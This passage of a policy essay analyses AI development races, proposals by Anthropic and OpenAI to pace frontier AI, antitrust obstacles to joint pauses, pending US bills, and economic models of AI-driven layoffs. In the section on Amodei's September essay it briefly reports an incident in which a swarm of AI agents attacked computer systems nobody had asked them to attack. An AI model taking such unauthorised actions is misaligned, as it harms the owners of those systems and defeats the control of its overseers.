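Experiments suggest that followers can be hard to restrain as well. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice moves it forward by 1.5 but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. In an experiment with a similar race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. This supports the idea that competition itself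 makes people take risks, although players in a short game may not behave like companies with investors and regulators.

### What if buyers do not pay for safety?

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the shared gain depends on buyers paying more for a safer product. If buyers paid only a fifth as much for each unit of safety as in the worked example, each company would add 0.05 units of safety without a rule. Meeting the minimums that raised both companies' earnings to 0.25 in that example would cost each company 0.25 and bring in only 0.1, so neither would build the product. A rule could still help both companies, but only if it required no more than 0.15 units from each.

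Buyers have good reason to pay for safety when accidents would cost them money, as in Tsoy's example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they have much less reason when the harm falls on others, as when people use AI to make sexual images of someone without consent. A minimum against such uses mainly protects third parties, and developers may simply bear the cost. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) adds that buyers who cannot easily switch suppliers have little power to reward a safer one. None of these models uses actual sales to estimate how much more buyers pay for safety, which is the evidence that would matter most.

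### What if there is a rival supply chain?

Even when buyers pay more for safety, some of the extra revenue may come from rivals' sales. Suppose a second developer and specialist sell a competing product, with the same costs and revenue shares as in the worked example. For each unit of safety that one pair adds, its revenue rises by 1 and the other pair's falls by *t*. If the law raises the safety of both products from 0.5 to 1, each pair gains 0.5 in revenue from its own improvement, loses 0.5*t* because of the other pair's, and spends 0.375 more on safety. All four companies gain only if *t* is below 0.25. If *t* is 0.5 or more, no minimum that binds both pairs equally can help them.

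Tsoy's results support the same conclusion. Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. For example, if four firms sell products halfway between unrelated and identical, a cost saving is worth twice as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry as a whole. These firms would earn more in total if they all agreed to do less safety work. A stricter minimum would reduce their combined profit unless it also led the provider to do enough of the work for them.

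Developers may also compete by spending less time on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. If buyers care more about getting a new model early than about how well it was tested, a common testing period removes that disadvantage, much as the effort cap did in the four-firm market. So a minimum is more likely to help all developers when they compete by saving time on safety than when they compete by offering more safety. A rival chain that the law doesn't cover would keep its advantage in either case.

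### What if the regulator gets the level wrong?

In the worked example, both companies gain from any rule that makes each of them add between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.75 they earn 0.1875, the same as without a rule. Above 0.75 they earn less than that, and above 1 they would not build the product. A regulator could easily stay within this range if it knew the companies' costs and revenue, but in practice it would have to estimate them.

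A rule that requires equal contributions from both companies changes nothing if it sets them too low, because each would have contributed more anyway, but it makes both worse off if it sets them too high. A cautious regulator could therefore start with modest minimums on both companies and raise them gradually. It could not safely do this with the specialist alone, because a modest minimum on only that company would backfire.

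A minimum can also affect specialists in different fields differently. In another example, Laufer and colleagues gave one developer three specialists, each in a different field, and a single minimum on the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this. But there might be no level that suits all three fields, in which case a regulator would have to set separate minimums for different uses or accept that some specialists would be worse off.

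## Whom would the limits AI companies now ask for help?

Some of the companies in such races have begun to ask for limits. The most detailed requests came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules that went beyond the disclosure laws Anthropic had supported until then. An outside tester would have to check every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

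In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers also had to slow down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

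### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

The September plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which required the consent of Anthropic's rivals and, for some kinds of agreement, government support. In the third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states.

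According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI indicated agreement. President Trump rejected it, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China and calling the companies' concerns a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them.

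At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early December, a White House group had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

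On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law and announced further steps that Anthropic would take without one. The table draws on Parekh's two accounts of the essay, *AI* (2026) and the second part of *AI* (2026).

| | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Has begun to give them employee-like access | The same access at every frontier developer |
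| **Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones** | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| **Pace of training** | Delays the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | An agency could block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards |

OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later, calling for shared limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people and disclosing that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that OpenAI proposed no waiting period and did not say who would enforce the limits. Altman and Amodei therefore agreed that developers should hold back together, but only Amodei asked for a law requiring it.

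### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Sacks was right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down alone. But if it agrees with its rivals to slow down, it may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, and the standard example is competitors agreeing to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause would take the same form, because rivals would be agreeing on when not to develop or sell their products.

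A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. A society of professional engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the dangers are catastrophic and mostly threaten people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

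The legal risk grows as a pause becomes more effective. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing prevents the others from carrying on. If they all sign a contract with inspections and penalties, the pause is more likely to hold, but the contract is also evidence of a conspiracy. As a compromise, each company could sign separately with the same auditor. That would be easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product.

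A promise by the federal government not to sue would leave some of this antitrust risk in place, because customers and state attorneys general could still go to court. A statute would largely remove it, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, even if they all stop work on the same day. In 1933, a single Act gave American cotton mills both binding limits and protection from antitrust cases.

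Antitrust law rightly subjects such agreements to scrutiny, because a pause that prevents a disaster could have the same terms as one that merely saves developers money. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead favours a narrow route for safety agreements but does not want a general exemption either. A statute at least lets legislators, rather than the companies that would profit from the restraint, set its terms.

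### Are the developers trapped?

Anthropic has described its position much as one of Mill's workers might. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would change which company led the race without giving anyone time to deliberate. Like the question researchers asked students about TikTok, the offer separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do if everyone joined in, although the students had money at stake when they answered.

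Supporters of this reading can also point to a 2023 letter that asked all AI developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. But Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Some developers may therefore have ignored the letter because they disagreed with it.

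The employees' letter of July 2026 is better evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier* that more than 1,000 people who worked at frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Many of them presumably owned shares in their employers, but the letter was not a company's lobbying position. The signers asked for the means to slow down, without agreeing on when to do so. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what "pacing" would mean in practice.

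Sacks's best evidence against the trap was that OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a law. Developers evidently have some room to hold back alone, as some models of the race predict when firms can watch each other. But both steps were short, and OpenAI's pause became public only two months later, so a rival that did not know about it could hardly have slowed down in response.

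Amodei also argues that developers would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, they would benefit from shared restraint. Each could spend longer on safety without falling behind its competitors, and all would face a lower risk of an accident that turned the public against the industry.

### Or would the rules protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company can be sincere about the danger and still favour rules that suit it. He believes Amodei means what he says, but observes that Anthropic was leading the race when it proposed to slow it, and that the company wanted the government to require tests and audits it already carried out. Such a rule would burden Anthropic less than its rivals.

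The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf noted that Amodei's worries had not led him to postpone the sale. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). When Amodei announced the waiting period eleven days later, they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. This rise is hard to reconcile with Trump's suggestion that the rules would bankrupt the industry. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic would profit from them, because share prices can move for many reasons in one morning, and investors may have been relieved that the voluntary wait was so short.

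Training costs give developers another private reason to want a common slowdown. If AI companies train ever larger models mainly to take customers from one another, a common limit would save them money even if no accident happened, as the effort cap did in the four-firm market. But customers could lose a great deal. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account a delay could greatly harm patients.

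Sacks suspected that the companies were also worried about lawsuits, since they would face enormous claims if their products made a damaging cyberattack possible. Amodei replied to this kind of charge in November, writing that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to slow down alone. It explains a request for a common rule only if the company also fears losing ground to its rivals, as the developers say they do.

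The critics' charge that the rules would crush small companies is weaker against the rules Amodei has described. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier, and his testing rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objected that someone with so large a stake in the race was asking for aggressive regulation. His stake is a good reason to read the proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they would exclude anyone.

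Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang dismisses the risks as overblown, sells the chips that developers use to train their models. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for those chips. In September Amodei suggested such a cap as one of two ways to slow development, but by November he preferred to restrict models according to what they could do and how well their developers had secured them.

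### What the bills would require

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It did not look like an attempt to burden rivals with expensive regulation. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that outside evaluators would have to assess frontier models but could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI.

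A law like that would protect all large developers, including Anthropic, from regulators. Hashim quotes a comment by Mowshowitz, who thought the company was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had some reason to be afraid, because in June the administration had used export controls to ban two of its models for a couple of weeks. After the leak, the company promised to revise the wording on state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

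By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft and California's SB 53, a disclosure law in effect since January 2026.

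| | Who would have to comply | What they would have to do | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (in force)** | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents | The developer |
| **Anthropic's October draft** | Frontier developers | Undergo outside evaluation and follow security rules | Evaluators that certify themselves |
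| **FRONTIER Act** | Frontier developers, with duties that depended on size in the July version | Undergo audits, assess risks and report incidents, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| **MONITOR Act** | Developers of advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Independent organisations |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Frontier developers | Meet government safety standards, and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities if the regulator requires them | Government evaluators inside the company |

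SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the fine alone would deter it little more than a £1 fine deterred the mill owners of Rochdale. The law's main effect is to let outsiders, including rivals, see what each developer says it is doing.

In models of the AI race, a common speed limit yields the largest shared gain, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to imposing one. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew or how much the developer put into research, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft's weakness is that most of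 its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time AI models may be very different, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

Audits and reports alone would not slow anyone, but they might make it easier for companies to trust each other to slow down. Requiring a licence to release a model, as in the MONITOR Act, would delay products but not necessarily the research behind them, since a company could keep using an unapproved model to build the next one. Amodei's November principles would close that gap by covering models that developers use only internally, and Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would too.

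### Small companies and newcomers

The type of threshold determines which small companies a rule covers. A revenue threshold exempts a start-up until it has many customers, while a computing-power threshold covers it as soon as it trains one large model, even if it has sold nothing. SB 53 uses both, so a developer with a large model and little revenue has lighter duties than an established company. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill as saying that the bill focused on a handful of companies.

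If audits, evaluators and reports cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), they would take up 2 percent of revenue at a company that earned $500 million and 0.02 percent at one that earned $50 billion. The expense would matter to the smaller company, but training a frontier model already costs far more than $10 million. Fixed compliance costs are therefore less likely to keep out a new frontier developer than they were to drive out small apps under Europe's data law.

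Delay could matter more than the cost of audits. An established company can live on revenue from its existing models while it waits for approval, but a newcomer with a single model has nothing to sell until the regulator approves it. If the newcomer spends $30 million a month and the regulator takes four months, the wait costs it $120 million, twelve times the hypothetical cost of the audits. A regulator could reduce this burden by setting a deadline for its decisions.

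### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. These open-weight models compete with the products of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their weights private and sell access. SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and treats publishing a frontier model's weights as releasing the model.

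A required test before release does not necessarily cost an open-weight developer more than other developers, but a rule requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models could exclude it from the market. A company that sells access can refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, users can remove the refusals and nobody can recall the copies. Above some level of capability, an open-weight developer might be unable to comply however much it spent, and its former users would have to buy access from someone else. Companies that sell access would profit from its exclusion. The danger may well justify excluding it, but that part of their profit would not be a gain from shared restraint.

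An American law would only partly cover Chinese developers. It can set conditions for selling a model to American customers, and it could bind American firms that host a Chinese model for others, but it cannot easily stop a laboratory in China from training a model or an individual from downloading it. Of the steps Amodei proposed, only an agreement with China would impose the same restraint on Chinese companies, and he acknowledged that its terms would be hard to verify.

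In the four-firm market, when three firms' effort was capped at 5, they earned 7.91 each and the uncapped firm earned 37.54. If an equipment shortage limited the uncapped firm's effort to 10, the three capped firms would earn 15 each and the uncapped firm would earn 30.

Controls on chip exports could create such a shortage. Amodei wants to keep them while the United States negotiates, and Mowshowitz reports that he supports three further bills on chips. Export controls make a domestic limit easier for American developers to bear, but they raise Chinese developers' costs and give them nothing in return. This half of the plan is therefore openly meant to hold rivals back, which its supporters justify on grounds of national security.

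Lifland and colleagues argue that an American limit would slow Chinese developers even without an agreement. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and could also steal American algorithms. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This is a reasonable reply to Trump's objection, but Chinese developers could still catch up if American ones slowed down more. The size of the American lead therefore limits how long a domestic slowdown could last before American companies lost customers.

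### Do the requests pass the tests from older trades?

Anthropic has bound itself first, but only to a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this wait inadequate and assumed, for argument's sake, that the dangerous stage of self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Even these figures overstate the delay, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The voluntary wait is a small enough burden for one company to bear alone, but the legal one would be much larger.

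A company that already follows a rule may also want the law to extend it to rivals, as did some shopkeepers who had always closed early. Anthropic already has outside evaluators, so a law that required them everywhere would add more to its rivals' costs than to its own. But the proposed speed limit is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic's own version applies only to models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If the law used the same trigger, the leading company would have to wait while a rival could put a weaker model to work at once. That would narrow Anthropic's lead whenever it was ahead.

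The effect of restricting models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards is harder to judge. The restriction would burden Anthropic less than its rivals if the company's safety work is as far ahead as it believes, but more if it leads only in capabilities. Much would depend on how the agency measured safety, and a company that helped design the tests would have an advantage.

It therefore matters who writes the rule and who enforces it. Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent if the industry paid them, or that they could scrutinize it effectively if they earned a fraction of what its employees earn. He expects them to apply for jobs at the companies they inspect. He notes that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model are in the banks only because the government requires it. Anthropic's October draft did little to address his objection, since it didn't require anyone to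 approve the evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would address part of it by having the government do the testing, although the government would still have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff.

The same company has asked for a speed limit that would probably burden it more than its rivals, evaluators that would burden it less, and, in October, a law that would have shielded every large developer from the states. No single motive explains all three. The speed limit is the most likely of the three to benefit all frontier developers, provided that the danger is as great as they say and the lead over China is long enough. If the danger is much smaller, developers might still save on training, but their customers would wait longer for better models and get little in return.

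The companies' statements cannot establish how much danger there is, and the companies give up nothing by supporting an essay. Their lobbying on particular clauses will be more informative. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. A developer would be giving up something it now has if it campaigned for binding limits on its own growth, with testers it did not choose, but not if it supported only audits it already passes.

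## Would limits on replacing workers with AI help the firms and workers bound?

The firms that buy AI may be caught in a race too. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A company that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but the people it dismisses then spend less, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) showed how this could leave every firm in a market with lower profits than if they had all replaced fewer people. If the paper is right, a legal limit on replacing workers could help the firms it restricts.

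### The layoff trap

In the model, *N* identical firms start with people doing every task. Each firm chooses the share of tasks, *α*, to hand to AI. A task costs *w* in wages or *c* in AI fees, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and *k* measures how fast that difficulty grows.

Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on what these firms sell. Those who lose their jobs replace a share *η* of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

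*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task changes by

*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − *kα*²/2,

where *ᾱ* is the average share automated across all the firms. If one firm automates another task, it keeps the whole saving *s*, but the lost sales are spread over *N* firms, so it bears only *ℓ*/*N*. It stops when the next task would cost as much to hand over as it gained, at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

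If the firms chose a common rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole of the lost sales and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose there are ten firms, and each task costs 1 in wages or 0.3 with AI, so *s* is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30 percent of lost wages, so *ℓ* is 0.35. If *k* is 1, each firm automates 66.5 percent of its tasks, although the firms would do best as a group if each automated 35 percent. The table shows how much one firm's profit rises or falls compared with no automation, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

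| | The other nine automate 35 percent | The other nine automate 66.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35 percent** | 6.1 | −3.8 |
| **This firm automates 66.5 percent** | 11.1 | 1.2 |

A firm earns more by automating 66.5 percent whatever the others do, just as Mill's workers earned more by staying for the tenth hour. When all the firms do this, they gain 1.2 percent instead of the 6.1 percent they could have gained. Workers' total income, including any lost income they replace, falls by 47 percent instead of 25 percent.

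More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears less of the damage. Two firms would each automate 52.5 percent of tasks, while a monopolist would automate 35 percent. A voluntary agreement would be hard to keep, partly because firms cannot easily see how many tasks a rival has automated. Even if they caught a rival cheating, they could not readily undo its investment.

### Would a cap work as well as a tax?

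Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that a firm imposes on its rivals. A firm that pays a tax *τ* stops at (*s* − *τ* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. Setting this equal to the joint optimum gives

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*),

which is 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.315 per task, in the example. Each firm then automates 35 percent.

Whether the firms gain depends on how the government uses the tax revenue. Each firm pays tax worth 11 percent of its original wage bill. If the government keeps the money, the firms end up 4.9 percent below where they would be with no automation, which is worse than if they had kept racing to automate. If it returns an equal lump sum to each firm, they gain the full 6.1 percent. Spending the revenue on dismissed workers would probably be fairer, but the firms would recover only what those workers spent on their products.

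The paper does not analyse a legal cap, but its formulas imply that a cap of 35 percent would also give identical firms the full 6.1 percent, without any tax or refund. The regulator would not need to set the cap very accurately, because any cap between 3.5 and 66.5 percent would leave all ten firms better off than no rule. A complete ban would leave them worse off, because they would lose the 1.2 percent they gain by racing.

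When firms differ, it is harder to help them with a single cap. Suppose AI saves five of the firms 0.9 per task and the other five 0.5, with everything else unchanged.

| Profit compared with no automation, as a percentage of the wage bill | Firms that save 0.9 | Firms that save 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 17.2 | −10.8 | 3.2 |
| **Cap of 35 percent** | 13.1 | −0.9 | 6.1 |
| **Cap of 72.5 percent** | 18.1 | −8.4 | 4.9 |
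| **Tax of 0.315, refunded equally** | 15.8 | 0.4 | 8.1 |

The strict cap hurts the firms that are best at using AI. The looser cap restricts only those firms, yet they still gain because each benefits when the other four hold back. It helps the remaining firms much less. The tax produces the largest total because it lets the firms that save most automate 55 percent of their tasks while the others automate 15 percent. With equal refunds, the firms that save most still lose a little, but the government could leave both groups better off by giving those firms larger fixed refunds. The refunds must not depend on how much a firm automates, or they would cancel the tax.

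A cap with tradable permits would match the tax. If each firm received permits for 35 percent of its tasks and could sell those it did not use, permits would trade at 0.315 and profits would be the same as in the table's last row.

A fixed cap also goes out of date as AI gets cheaper. If the saving in the original example rose from 0.7 to 0.8 per task, the joint optimum would rise to 45 percent. The same tax would lead firms to that level, while the old cap would hold them at 35 percent. But the tax would also have to change if dismissed workers found new jobs more quickly, or if AI did more work per task than people do and firms automated to take market share from one another. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue more generally that any fixed policy is too fragile, because it commits the government to one view of whether AI will replace workers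 or assist them.

Both rules require counting automated tasks. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival could never see. But a cap based on past staffing would miss a new firm that has three employees, uses a great deal of AI, and has dismissed nobody. That firm could take customers from older firms that had to keep their workers.

### Does the spending really disappear?

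The firms' gain depends heavily on how quickly dismissed workers recover their income. If workers replaced 90 percent of their lost wages instead of 30 percent, firms would automate 69.5 percent of tasks when 65 percent was best, and a perfect cap would raise profits by only 0.1 percent of the wage bill. If workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses, but they expect the problem to shrink as people retrain.

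A basic income would not help in their model. It pays everyone the same, employed or not, so it raises sales without changing what a firm gains from dismissing one more worker. The campaigner Scott Santens objected in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this result follows from how the paper defines a basic income. He argued that people with a secure income could afford to retrain or wait for a good job, and so would recover more of their lost wages. If this raised the share they recovered from 30 to 50 percent, the gap between what the firms do and what is best for them would narrow from 31.5 points to 22.5. Santens cited a study which found that Alaska's annual dividend did not reduce employment. That finding eases the worry that people would be less willing to work, but it does not show that dismissed workers found better jobs. The paper also warned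 against applying its result to every kind of basic income.

The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, but relaxing this assumption changes the result less than one might expect. Firms would still automate 63.6 percent of tasks if owners spent half their profits on them, and 51.6 percent if owners spent nine-tenths.

A more serious objection is that money spent elsewhere is not lost to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), written before the paper appeared, argued that if AI produces more, someone receives the income, and prices adjust. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht answered another forecast of collapse with the related point that when AI cuts a software company's revenue, it also cuts the costs of that company's customers. If the owners of automated firms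 spend their profits on holidays and new buildings, hotels and builders gain some of the sales that the ten firms lose. A cap might help the ten firms partly by keeping customers' money from going to other industries.

Buyers would also pay for part of the firms' gain. Each firm in the basic model always produces the same amount, so when spending falls, the price falls and buyers get the same goods for less. In the example, a 35 percent cap would keep the price of each unit 0.11 of a wage higher than without a rule. The firms' profit would rise by less than half of that. Many buyers are workers whose jobs the cap would save, and they would be better off overall, but a pensioner would just pay more. The paper measures profits and wages in money, which by its own account understates what consumers gain when AI raises output.

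*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a broader model, which suggests that automation could raise or lower overall consumption. Households in the model can save, change skills and own shares in automated production. Automation lowered consumption when it made retraining harder and few people owned the gains, and raised it when productivity grew strongly and ownership was wider. With rough American data, the model placed the United States near the boundary between these outcomes.

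Foreign rivals weaken the case for a national cap. If a 35 percent cap bound only five of the ten firms, those five would gain 0.6 percent over no automation, half their gain with no rule, while the other five would gain 6.7 percent. The cap would have to cover at least six firms for the restricted ones to do better than with no rule. Even this is optimistic, because unrestricted firms in the model cannot use their lower costs to take customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge on imports, like those some governments use for carbon.

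No one has yet observed the trap in practice. The paper suggests looking for industries where profits fall while many firms lay off staff, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. But it acknowledges that layoffs had not been large enough for such a fall to show up. Customer support would be a good place to look, because thousands of firms there are replacing staff at the same time.

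### When a temporary limit might be enough

In the layoff trap, a firm would return to heavy automation as soon as the government lifted the rule. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a market where a firm might keep its workers instead. Local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, can either keep a full team working with AI or let AI do much of the team's work. A team costs the same however much business the firm has, but its better service leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales. An automated firm has a smaller payroll but pays an outside AI supplier for every job. A team is therefore worth keeping only if the firm has enough customers, and many of those customers are other firms' employees.

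In an invented example, a full team costs a firm 60 in wages, and automation halves that. After paying for AI but before wages, a firm with a full team keeps 90% of its sales, and an automated firm keeps 58%. Workers spend half their wages locally, so each firm sells 100 if all firms keep their teams and 85 if they all automate.

| This firm's profit | The others keep their teams | The others automate |
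|---|---|---|
| **It keeps its team** | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| **It automates** | 28.0 | 19.3 |

This firm does best by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate, but all of them earn about a third less if they all automate. This is a coordination problem, like the one faced by the friends who went to different churches. A rule requiring every firm to keep a team would help all of them, and the government could later repeal it without starting a new round of layoffs.

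Banerjee and Wang propose a payment from automated firms to those that keep their teams, similar to the credits that makers of petrol cars buy from makers of electric ones in California and China. It would cost the public nothing and would end once all the firms had rebuilt their teams. Rebuilding is expensive, though, and may not be worthwhile if too few teams are left, so a rule would do the most good before the layoffs.

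This result holds only under fairly particular conditions. Much of the money that automated firms pay for AI has to leave the area, which is more plausible for a town than for a country with its own AI companies. If dismissed workers soon earn as much elsewhere and keep spending locally, the bad outcome disappears. In some trades, AI working alone may be more profitable, so firms would lose from having to keep workers alongside it. Layoffs in those trades could still leave other firms with fewer customers.

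### Workers who cannot borrow

Other economists would slow automation even if firms did each other no harm. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, note that when people lose their jobs to machines, their earnings usually rise again after they retrain or change occupation. Many cannot borrow against that later income to get through the bad years, so a dollar lost now hurts them far more than a dollar gained in ten years helps. Firms ignore this when deciding when to automate, because they compare present and future profits at the market interest rate.

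In a model fitted to the American economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

| | Change in welfare, measured as a change in consumption |
|---|---|
| **Workers in automated occupations** | +0.80 percent |
| **Other workers** | −0.19 percent |
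| **Later generations** | −0.08 percent |
| **Society as a whole** | +0.20 percent |

The policy helps the workers whom automation would displace but leaves everyone else slightly worse off. Beraja and Zorzi show that, in theory, a tax combined with help for people changing jobs could make the displaced workers better off without hurting the others, but the tax they calculated does not achieve this. Their 2022 working paper put the overall gain at 4 percent, twenty times the published figure, so the size of the benefit seems to depend a good deal on modeling choices.

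Firms gain nothing from shared restraint here, because the problem would exist even if a firm had no rivals. The case for the tax is closer to the case for making pit owners cover old shafts, since both measures protect people harmed by a firm's decision. Direct payments could protect them too, but the government would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 to help them as much as the tax does. In total, this would cost far more than the existing American programme for workers displaced by trade.

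### Does AI make the remaining workers work harder?

The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune that less work could mean a shorter week, a longer retirement or more holidays instead of fewer workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong*). If AI did 40 percent of all work, a country could have 40 percent unemployment or a three-day week. People would work the same total hours either way, but with a three-day week everyone would share the free time and the lost pay.

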